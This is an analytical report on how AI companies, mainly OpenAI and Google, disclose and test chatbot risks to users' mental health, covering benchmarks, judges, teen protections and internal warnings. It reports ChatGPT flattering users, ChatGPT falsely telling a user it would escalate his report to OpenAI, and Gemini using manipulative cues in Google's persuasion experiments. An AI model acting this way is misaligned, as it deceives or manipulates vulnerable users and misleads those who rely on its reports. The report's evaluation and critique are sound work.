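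The decision resembles the one OpenAI made in April 2025, after which it promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. This one is easier to defend, because the live experiment measured bad answers rather than user satisfaction. But the warning was also stronger than the testers' doubts in April. It came from a formal test on self-harm, where an error can be fatal, and OpenAI had built that test to catch what its other tests missed.

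Testing with simulated users seems to have worked as intended. On the prepared conversations, Sol was significantly worse only for gore and sexual content. Those conversations had included self-harm in October 2025. If they still did, only the tests with simulated users revealed the problem with self-harm. OpenAI also tested Sol at its lowest reasoning setting because that is closest to how most people use ChatGPT, so an unusual configuration can't explain the fall.

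OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, since it could have avoided awkward questions by publishing only the live result. It could still have made the decision easier to judge by stating in advance how far a self-harm score may fall before it delays a release. Without such a limit, staff have to decide what counts as acceptable when the model is finished and the launch is close.

If OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with Sol after its August update, part of Astra's gain on self-harm may only have made up for the drop in Sol's score from that update.

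### The first tests for under-18s

The August system card was also OpenAI's first to include separate tests for users under 18. ChatGPT's rules for teenagers are stricter in several areas, including sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance, so a reply that passes the adult test can fail the teenage one. For example, the model should refuse romantic roleplay with teenagers and should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

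OpenAI took the test cases from difficult real conversations. The subjects it listed included self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods, graphic violence and sexual content, but not emotional reliance, which many parents would probably want to know about.

The company described the new models' performance as strong, "including gains" on sexual content and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, but it reported no statistically significant differences from the versions of GPT-5.5 it tested. The gains may therefore be due to chance, and the safest reading is that the new models treat teenagers about as well as the old ones did.

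These tests show how the model behaves when the rules for teenagers apply, but ChatGPT must first identify the user as a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published twelve days after the update, the service moves users to the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18. A 15-year-old who claims to be 22 and writes like an adult may therefore get the adult rules.

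The teenage version also includes features that no score for the model covers, such as alerts to parents. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes an outside test in which a tester posed as a suicidal child and the linked parent's account received no alert. Every reply in such a conversation could comply with OpenAI's policy even if the alert failed.

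### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI released a test that covers much more than emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes it as an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on crises and judged every answer by the same broad criteria. But people also ask ChatGPT about ordinary stress, a difficult marriage, or how to support a depressed friend, and a good answer to those questions has to do much more than avoid forbidden content.

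Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models in an outside test handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest.

The benchmark consists of 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a Chinese news brief. They range from everyday worries to emergencies, and the users include teenagers, adults and carers. Experts from 22 countries wrote 5,262 weighted criteria for judging the answers, a little over four per conversation.

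With specific criteria, graders can reward helpful answers as well as penalise dangerous ones. In a hypothetical example, a father asks how to talk to his daughter about her self-harm. An answer might earn five points for telling him to ask her directly about suicide, three for advising him to stay calm, one for suggesting a doctor and one for acknowledging that he is frightened. A curt refusal would earn no points because it does none of these things.

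The weights matter as much as the criteria. In this example, an answer that does everything except mention suicide gets half the points, the same as one that mentions only suicide. Giving either answer half marks is a clinical judgment, and averaging over 1,215 conversations hides such judgments. A model that is excellent on everyday stress but poor in emergencies could get the same total as one that is decent at both.

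Tests of this kind also tend to reward long answers, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI corrects for this on HealthBench, its older test of general medical conversations. Answers longer than 2,000 characters lose 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, and shorter ones gain at the same rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters in August, so the correction raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. The correction seems even more important for mental health, because someone having a panic attack may not read past the second sentence.

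Covering many languages is a strength, but it leaves few conversations in each. If OpenAI divided them evenly, there would be about 64 per language. If a model handled 90% of those well, its score would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate weakness in one language.

Because the benchmark is open, researchers can run it on any company's model and dispute individual criteria. Developers can also train on it, deliberately or because the conversations end up in their training data, and then scores may rise faster than real performance. So OpenAI still needs private tests, and it has added MentalHealthBench to its existing ones instead of replacing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) include both the benchmark and the simulated conversations.

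### Comparing one system card with the next

OpenAI issued at least five system cards between 6 August and 17 November 2026, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A trend line through their self-harm scores would mean very little. OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and test conversations change over time, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. It had already introduced harder conversations because models were getting close to full marks on the earlier ones, so a model's published score can fall even if the model has improved.

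To deal with this, OpenAI runs older models through the current test and prints their scores next to the new model's. This makes each comparison fair, but it usually includes only a recent predecessor, so a slow decline could go unnoticed. For example, a test might reliably detect only drops of three points or more. If five releases in a row were each one point worse than the last, all five system cards could correctly report no significant difference, even though the fifth model would be five points worse than the model before those five.

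OpenAI avoided this in the GPT-5.1 card by comparing the new model with both the August and October versions of GPT-5. It could go further by testing every release on the same conversations with the same judge. That test would eventually become too easy to show progress, but it would still show if a later model got worse.

### Who marks the answers

OpenAI writes the policy, chooses the conversations and runs the judge. If the judge misses the same problems as the model, it may approve mistakes that a clinician would notice immediately. For example, a judge trained on OpenAI's idea of a warm answer might not flag warmth that encourages a lonely user to stay up talking.

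Some evidence suggests the choice of judge makes little difference to rankings. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) selected the mental health conversations from HealthBench, had clinicians review the selection, and scored models with judges from three companies. The judges ranked the models almost identically, which makes it less likely that each judge favours its own company's models.

Judges can rank models identically and still give them very different scores. One judge might pass 95% of one model's answers and 90% of another's, while a stricter judge passes 85% and 80%. Both rank the first model higher, but the stricter judge fails it three times as often. All the judges also worked from the same criteria, so their agreement can't show that the criteria are right. *HealthBench-Psych* warns against treating scores on fixed conversations as evidence that a model is safe for mental health support.

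OpenAI could follow Anthropic in letting outsiders check some of its work, for example by releasing a sample of its simulated conversations along with the judge's verdicts. Clinicians could then grade the same replies, which would show readers how often clinicians would fail a reply that the judge had passed.

### Testing the model without the product

OpenAI tests the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards so that the model doesn't depend on them to catch its mistakes. This is a sensible way to test safety, but ChatGPT users also get helpline banners, reminders to take breaks and software that can pass a sensitive conversation to a safer model. If those safeguards work, the published scores make ChatGPT look more dangerous than it is.

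The safeguards in consumer apps may not add much. The independent evaluator Transluce found that, apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the apps than through the interface that developers use. This makes it less likely that the safeguards explain why OpenAI's live experiment in August 2026 looked better than its self-harm test.

Other parts of the product, such as memory, can make a model behave worse. Simulated users usually start with no history, but a real user may have told ChatGPT over the past year about his divorce, his drinking and his quarrels with his brother. To find out how the product responds to users like him, OpenAI would have to run its simulated users on accounts with similar histories, with memory and all the safeguards switched on.

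## What Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and companion apps have published

Google has published large studies of manipulation and safety scores for its Gemini models, but the scores are too general to show how Gemini treats someone in distress. Meta and Character.AI have announced restrictions on what teenagers can use. These restrictions may be useful protections, but the announcements don't answer any of the five questions about what chatbot use does to people.

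### Google: crisis support in Gemini

Google said on 7 April 2026 that when Gemini detects signs of a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, it shows a panel from which the user can call, text or chat with a hotline (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). The option to contact a hotline then stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This is a sensible precaution, because the option still works even if the model's replies get worse as the conversation goes on. But the panel helps only if the software recognises the crisis, and Google didn't say how often it fails to.

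Google also said it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, and instead to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". For example, if a man writes that the planes over his house are following him, Gemini might acknowledge that this must be frightening and then explain that he lives under a flight path. OpenAI tests its models for a similar skill and publishes the scores, but Google's post includes none, so readers can't tell how often Gemini does this.

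With minors, Gemini is not supposed to act as a companion, claim to be human, or use language that simulates intimacy or expresses needs, which would presumably rule out "I missed you today." Google listed the protections against emotional dependence only for minors, although adults can become dependent too.

In the post, Google also promised $30 million over three years to crisis helplines around the world. The money may well help more people than any change to Gemini, but it doesn't fund research into how Gemini affects its users. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* connects the announcement with a growing number of lawsuits over chatbots and emotional dependence. The lawsuits may explain the timing, but they aren't evidence of whether the changes work.

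Google could publish the share of weekly users who see the crisis panel as a rough estimate of how many are in crisis, since its software has to classify a conversation before showing the panel. That share would probably overstate the true rate, because showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a careful company would accept many false alarms. It also wouldn't be directly comparable with OpenAI's narrower estimate for suicidal planning or intent.

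Google may soon alert parents when their children discuss self-harm with Gemini. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in November that the company appeared to be building this feature. At the time, Gemini filtered its replies to children but had no way to report their chats to parents. The software was unfinished, so Google may still change or drop the feature.

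### Google: what the Gemini scores cover

Google publishes a model card, its shorter equivalent of a system card, for each new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) report the same five automated tests. Each result is the change from an earlier model, and lower numbers are better in every row except tone.

| Automated test | Gemini 3 Pro compared with 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash compared with 3 Flash |
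|---|---|---|
| Safety of text replies | −10.4% | −3.9% |
| Safety in several languages | +0.2% | −2.6% |
| Safety of replies to images | +3.1% | 0% |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% | +8.9% |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% | +0.8% |

Neither card has a separate score for self-harm, delusions, emotional dependence or sycophancy. Google's policies do forbid promoting suicide, but they also cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and bad medical advice. A single score for all of these can hide a serious problem in one of them.

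Suppose Google tests six policy areas equally. If violations fall by 14 percentage points in five areas and rise by 7.6 points in the sixth, the average still falls by 10.4 points, the same figure as for Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody outside Google can tell whether something like this happened. The card also doesn't give the starting rate of violations.

The tone score measures how Gemini sounds when it refuses a request, so it isn't a general measure of flattery or coldness. A reply that agrees with a user's delusion wouldn't count towards the score, because it doesn't refuse anything.

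The two columns also can't be added together to show progress over time, because they compare different pairs of models. Google also says it has improved the tests since earlier cards, so the new results are not directly comparable with the old ones.

Google has almost certainly studied more than it has published. It describes the scores in its model cards as results for "some of" its internal safety evaluations, without explaining why it left out the rest. It also had specialist teams look for problems outside its strict policies and reported that they found "no egregious concerns". These teams may have tested for dependence or sycophancy, but the cards don't list the problems they looked for.

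The Gemini 3 Pro card does contain one important warning, listing "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as one of two main risks. (The other is that users can trick the model into breaking its rules.) OpenAI's similar admission three months earlier was specifically about safety, but Google DeepMind didn't say whether Gemini's replies become less safe, less accurate or both. It also didn't give a failure rate or say how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears. A parent could reasonably take the warning as a reason to be careful about long chats, but it is too vague to explain what goes wrong.

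### Google: experiments on manipulation

Google's most detailed research on how its models influence people comes from its tests for severe risks. Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and last updated it on 17 April 2026. The framework sets thresholds at which a model could be dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause additional harm on a severe scale.

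Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two tests. The first measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics. A second chatbot plays a person discussing a decision with Gemini, and software counts the manipulative cues in Gemini's replies. In one version, Gemini's only instruction is to help the person decide. In another, it has to persuade the person to adopt a particular position and may use manipulative techniques.

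The second test measured whether the tactics work on people. Google recruited 610 participants in Britain through Prolific, an online research platform. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, while others read flashcards with common arguments about the same topic. Everyone rated their opinion before and after. The researchers also checked whether participants were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

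Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google concluded that it was well short of the threshold. Manipulation may not account for all of the difference from the flashcards, because a chatbot, unlike flashcards, can answer a person's objections, and a good answer may be enough to change someone's mind.

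The first test's result was more worrying for ordinary users, because Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro even when it was told only to help someone reach a decision. Google didn't publish the rates, but said it had seen no evidence that the extra cues made the model better at manipulating people.

That reassurance is limited because the experiment with people didn't test Gemini under ordinary instructions. Participants either talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them or read flashcards, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra cues affect someone who asks Gemini for help with a decision.

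The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the two models. If 30% of people signed a petition after talking to the old model and 35% did after talking to the new one, an experiment with 421 people per model would fail to detect the difference about two-thirds of the time.

Google followed this with a much larger project of nine studies, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). This time, some participants talked to a chatbot that had no explicit instruction to manipulate them. The studies included simulated investments and choices between dietary supplements. The models used manipulative tactics most when researchers told them to, and they were least effective at manipulating people on health topics.

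The health result offers limited reassurance, because choosing a supplement is very different from deciding whether to stop taking an antidepressant. Google found that success at manipulation in one area did not predict success in another, and warned that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

Manipulation is also a different problem from sycophancy. The chatbot in Google's experiment tried to move people towards a position the researchers had chosen, while a sycophantic chatbot strengthens whatever the user already believes. A chatbot can do a great deal of harm by agreeing with a woman who is convinced that her sister is poisoning her. Emotional dependence is even further from what the experiments measured, since it needn't involve any change of opinion.

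Google treats manipulation mainly as something a malicious person might use a model to do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists it under misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable way to plan for propaganda or fraud, but a lonely person can become dependent on a chatbot without anyone misusing it, so a model could stay below Google's manipulation threshold and still be bad for many of its users.

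The manipulation chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is about fifteen pages long, up from about four in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It includes a section on independent external testing.

Outsiders can also build on the earlier work, because Google released all the materials needed to run its studies with human participants. A university team could keep the basic design, let people use the chatbot for a month instead of one conversation, and replace the questions about opinions with questionnaires on loneliness and attachment. The team would still have no access to Gemini users' conversations. Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how Google's chatbot app differs from the interface that developers use, but the insights into real users' conversations came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

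### Meta: restrictions on AI characters for teenagers

Meta offers a general AI assistant and AI characters, which are chatbots that play a particular personality. In October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with the characters. They added that Meta uses AI to identify users who are probably teenagers and applies its teen protections to them even if they claim to be adults.

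Fortune (2025) reported that parents could also block individual characters and get "insights" into what their children discussed with them, but could not read the full chats. Parents could not turn off Meta's assistant, which the company said would remain available for information and education, with age-appropriate protections for teenagers.

In January 2026, Meta went further and stopped teenagers from using the existing characters anywhere in the world. It called the pause temporary, and *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the company was building special versions for teenagers. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reported that the pause followed reports of sexual conversations between characters and teenagers, and a Reuters report on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The pause also came a week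 before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026).

Teenagers kept access to Meta's assistant during the pause on AI characters, and people can get attached to a general-purpose chatbot too. A boy who used to tell an AI character about his day can tell the assistant instead, in which case the pause would have changed the chatbot's personality without ending the habit.

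Meta is unusually well placed to find out whether this happened because it also runs Instagram, where many teenagers message each other. It could compare teenagers who had used the characters heavily with similar teenagers who had not, and check whether the heavy users sent more messages to friends after the pause or just moved to the assistant. The pause applied to all teenagers at once, so the results wouldn't be distorted by which of them chose to stop. Message counts are a poor measure of friendship, and parents might object to the analysis, but Meta could publish totals without anyone reading the messages.

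The insights for parents could also be useful for research. Meta presumably sorts conversations by topic to produce them, so it could also report how many teenagers discuss self-harm or loneliness with a character. It would need to publish the error rates of that sorting too, for the same reasons that OpenAI should.

Neither these announcements nor the pause shows whether the characters made teenagers lonelier or more dependent. A company may withdraw a product because it found harm in its own research, or because it expects bad publicity and a difficult trial. Meta has promised to build new versions, which suggests it thinks the problems can be fixed, but outsiders can't judge whether the replacements are safer without knowing what went wrong with the old ones.

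### Character.AI, Replika and the fate of user data

Character.AI announced a ban on teenagers in autumn 2025. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the company was facing several lawsuits over child safety, including one from a mother who says its chatbots pushed her teenage son to kill himself.

A ban can prevent future harm, but it also ends relationships that some users may have cared about. Some teenagers may have been relieved to stop, while others may have moved to a less careful service. Following them for a few months would have shown how common each reaction was and helped other companies that are considering a ban.

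Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 has made such research harder. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive users' data along with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

The buyer will decide whether researchers can study adults' conversations. Any informal understanding with the old management may not bind the buyer, so a researcher would need a written agreement that survives the sale. The new owner also has less reason to investigate harm that happened before it took over, unless it expects to be sued over that harm.

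Leaving out teenagers' data protects their privacy, which many families will welcome, but those records also contain some of the best evidence of how teenagers used companion chatbots before the ban. If the records are deleted, nobody will be able to count how many users showed signs of dependence. Lawsuits may preserve the conversations of teenagers who came to harm, but not those of the many others who used the same characters without any obvious problem. Researchers need both groups to tell which kinds of conversation made harm more likely.

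The research on lonely Chinese students is evidence about Replika, but it would count as disclosure by the company only if Replika had run the study or supplied data for it. A company can quote a favourable study by outsiders while keeping its own less favourable figures private.

### Copilot usage reports and Grok model cards

Reports on how people use Microsoft's Copilot can help estimate how common emotional use is, but not how it affects people. Copilot is also part of Microsoft's office software, so conversations about work emails could make emotional use look rare as a share of the total.

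A company's statement of principle doesn't show how its chatbot behaves. If Microsoft said that it doesn't want its AI to seem human, for example, users would still need test results to know whether Copilot encourages them to treat it as a person.

xAI publishes model cards for its chatbot, Grok, but it also offers companion characters, whose instructions can make the same underlying model much more affectionate or agreeable. A low sycophancy score for Grok would therefore be weak evidence that a character designed to flirt is not sycophantic. To measure that, xAI would have to rerun the test with the character's own instructions and voice, preferably over a long conversation.

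### The companies compared

The table shows what a search up to 5 December 2026 found. "Published" means the company has released substantial evidence on the question, even if it is weak. "Unknown" means the search was too limited to establish whether the company has published anything.

Google is marked "partly" for studies of people because its experiments measured manipulation, not loneliness or dependence. Anthropic is marked "partly" for prevalence because it counted conversations instead of people. It is also marked "partly" for failures because it has reported poor test results and sycophantic advice but has not published a detailed account of a faulty release, as OpenAI has. The last column covers protective product changes, which don't answer any of the five questions.

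| Company | Studies of people | Prevalence | Test scores | Accounts of failures | Outside access | Protective changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published | Published | Published | Published | Partly | Published |
| Anthropic | Published | Partly | Published | Partly | Partly | Published |
| Google | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Published |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Published |
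| Character.AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Published |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Replika | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

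## Checking public statements against internal evidence

Companies rarely publish their employees' warnings, the risks they chose not to measure or the safety proposals they shelved. Some of this has come out through journalists, lawsuits and former employees. Most of these disclosures concern OpenAI, which may make the company look worse than competitors whose staff have said less in public.

Journalists can interview many employees and compare their accounts, but readers can't question an anonymous employee or see the messages he describes. An account is more credible when several employees give it, though they may all have heard it from one colleague.

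A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which gives only one side's version of events. Internal documents are better evidence because employees usually wrote them before any lawsuit. In New Mexico, internal Meta documents became public in January 2026. But lawyers choose which documents to file, and an email from one worried employee doesn't show that anyone measured the problem. A finding by a judge or jury is stronger evidence. In a March 2026 verdict about social media rather than chatbots, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm from addictive design features, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer.

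Former employees know how a company makes decisions, but their direct knowledge stops when they leave. Steven Adler led OpenAI's product safety team until 2024, according to Deepfake Watch. He can speak first-hand about the company's ban on erotic content in 2021, but not about the sycophantic update of April 2025.

### What The New York Times found inside OpenAI

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its November 2025 investigation. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

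The earliest warnings they described came in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Replika then used OpenAI's language model, and many of its users had fallen in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the newspaper that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

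This is strong evidence that OpenAI's staff knew about the general danger, because Krueger and Adler spoke under their own names about things they had seen themselves. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, since Replika was a companion app running on a much older model.

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, confirmed on the record that the emails had put this new behaviour "on our radar".

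But OpenAI did not know how many such conversations there were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company could probably have counted conversations involving delusions by adding a question to the classifiers from its work with MIT. It had not made a count, so it probably wasn't hiding one when it published no figures that spring. In some ways that is worse than hiding a count, since nobody inside the company knew the scale of the problem either.

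The investigation also adds to OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update. Staff called the new version HH. In the A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, according to three employees.

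OpenAI had publicly described testers who felt that the model was slightly off. The newspaper reported a more specific warning, in which the staff who knew ChatGPT's tone best named the fault. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI admitted that staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while. But someone who read only the company's account could easily think that testers had felt a vague unease nobody could explain.

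The rollback also did less than users might have assumed, because it returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered too flattering. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

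### Break reminders and the pressure to grow

The MIT study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. According to The New York Times, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

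The criticism had merit, because some of the study's results no longer held after it was revised. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so OpenAI didn't need strong evidence to try one.

Commercial pressure continued after OpenAI had made the model safer. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. The New York Times reported this after four employees told it about the message. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

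That is a fair answer for someone who returns every day for help with spreadsheets, but for someone becoming dependent, returning every day is part of the problem. A 5% rise in daily users could come from either group, so OpenAI would need a separate measure of dependence to know whether the growth was healthy. The memo is good evidence of what the company wanted, but it doesn't show that anyone weakened a safeguard to get it.

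Altman had written publicly that serious problems can arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Some outside mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Both claims could be right, because a person can be prone to delusions for decades without having one, so the number of people at risk can be far larger than the number who show signs in any week.

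### The planned adult mode

On 14 October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues and would allow erotic content for verified adults. The same day, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of outside advisers who would pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI told The New York Times that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being, which means it announced the feature before it had the council's answer.

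All eight advisers warned against OpenAI's adult mode, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the feature. One adviser cited people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

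The concern about minors was well founded. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI's age detection mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would be treated as adults. Many of them would never have looked for erotica, and the software may have improved since the error rate was measured.

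One of the advisers told The Observer in February 2026 that the council had opposed the feature, and a second person close to the council confirmed this. The two newspapers may have relied on some of the same people, since the council had only eight members, but the objection is still among the better-supported claims about OpenAI's internal debates. According to the Pulitzer Center version of the investigation, OpenAI at first decided to go ahead anyway, which the adviser called a "sobering experience".

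The Financial Times reported in March that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI said it had delayed the launch to focus on higher priorities, and that it still believed in "treating adults like adults". Some employees argued that pornography contradicted the company's mission, and investors worried about regulators and business customers. The advisers' objection may have helped stop the launch, but it was apparently not enough on its own, since OpenAI was free to ignore the council and had first decided to go ahead anyway.

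The advisers couldn't check OpenAI's figures either, because they did not know how the company had estimated that more than half a million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. The anonymous adviser called some things "opaque" and wanted more information. The council's existence is therefore no reason to trust the estimate more.

### The people who read disturbing chats

OpenAI has people read some conversations. In August 2025, it said that when it detects someone planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation. The team can ban the account, and OpenAI may tell the police if the threat is serious and imminent. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In a later post about its plans for privacy, it wrote that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a "small, highly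 vetted team".

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Her account is good evidence of what the job was like, but she saw only the conversations that reached her and can't know how many didn't.

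OpenAI and its critics agree that the team is small, and no team could read everything. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each person would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff. Software therefore has to choose what staff read, and the wait for urgent cases matters most. OpenAI could publish the typical wait and the share of flagged cases that nobody reads without revealing anything about its users.

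Some users may also believe that a person is reading their conversation when nobody is. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, with Brooks's permission. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. A user who believes this may never send a real report.

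Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that OpenAI could have detected the problem, but not that anyone there ran those tools on his conversations or saw the results.

### Adler's case for regular figures

Adler thinks OpenAI should prove its safety claims with data. In a New York Times essay, also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he argued that Altman had given little evidence that the mental health risks were gone. He added that a company can test a model for sycophancy with less than $10 of computing power, so cost did not excuse OpenAI's failure to detect it in April.

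He proposed that OpenAI publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. He called the October 2025 estimates a small step because OpenAI had left out earlier rates that would show any improvement.

The timing of the estimates makes this omission more serious. OpenAI's safety team analysed the conversations after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, according to The New York Times. If the conversations were as recent as the analysis, the 0.07% figure applies to users of GPT-5, the safer model. The rate in April, when GPT-4o was still the default, could have been the same or several times higher.

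Adler's criticism applies more to the counts of users than to the model's answers. In the same October post, OpenAI did compare answers over time, and estimated that bad ones had fallen by 65% in challenging mental health conversations, which gives Altman's claim some support. Deepfake Watch went further than Adler and called statistics without historical context little more than "corporate theater". This is too harsh, because outsiders could learn roughly how many people were involved from even one estimate, and OpenAI could have kept it private.

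Quarterly figures would be precise enough to be useful. Suppose OpenAI checked a random two million users each quarter and the share of users flagged rose from 0.07% to 0.08%, or from about 1,400 users to about 1,600. A standard statistical test would detect that change about 95% of the time. Keeping the method the same from one quarter to the next would be harder than achieving this precision.

OpenAI has since met part of Adler's demand. It now publishes mental health test scores with its new models, often more than once a quarter, but those scores describe the models, not their users. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, noted that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. The report's published figures covered time spent, not distress.

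Journalists have had to keep using the old rates. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the October 2025 rate to estimate how many people express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. OpenAI had released several models in those ten months.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

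The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If this is true, OpenAI could have stopped such conversations. But stopping them might not have been best, since a suicidal person might then have nobody to talk to. It would be more revealing to learn whether OpenAI had ever tested how ending a conversation this way affects people.

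OpenAI has expressed sympathy for the family. It argues that the complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats that need more context, and that the full picture includes "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. It has also argued that he violated its terms of service, according to the Pulitzer Center version of The Observer's investigation. The complete transcripts should show whether the quotations were misleading. The terms of service may affect who is liable, but they are irrelevant to what OpenAI had measured or knew.

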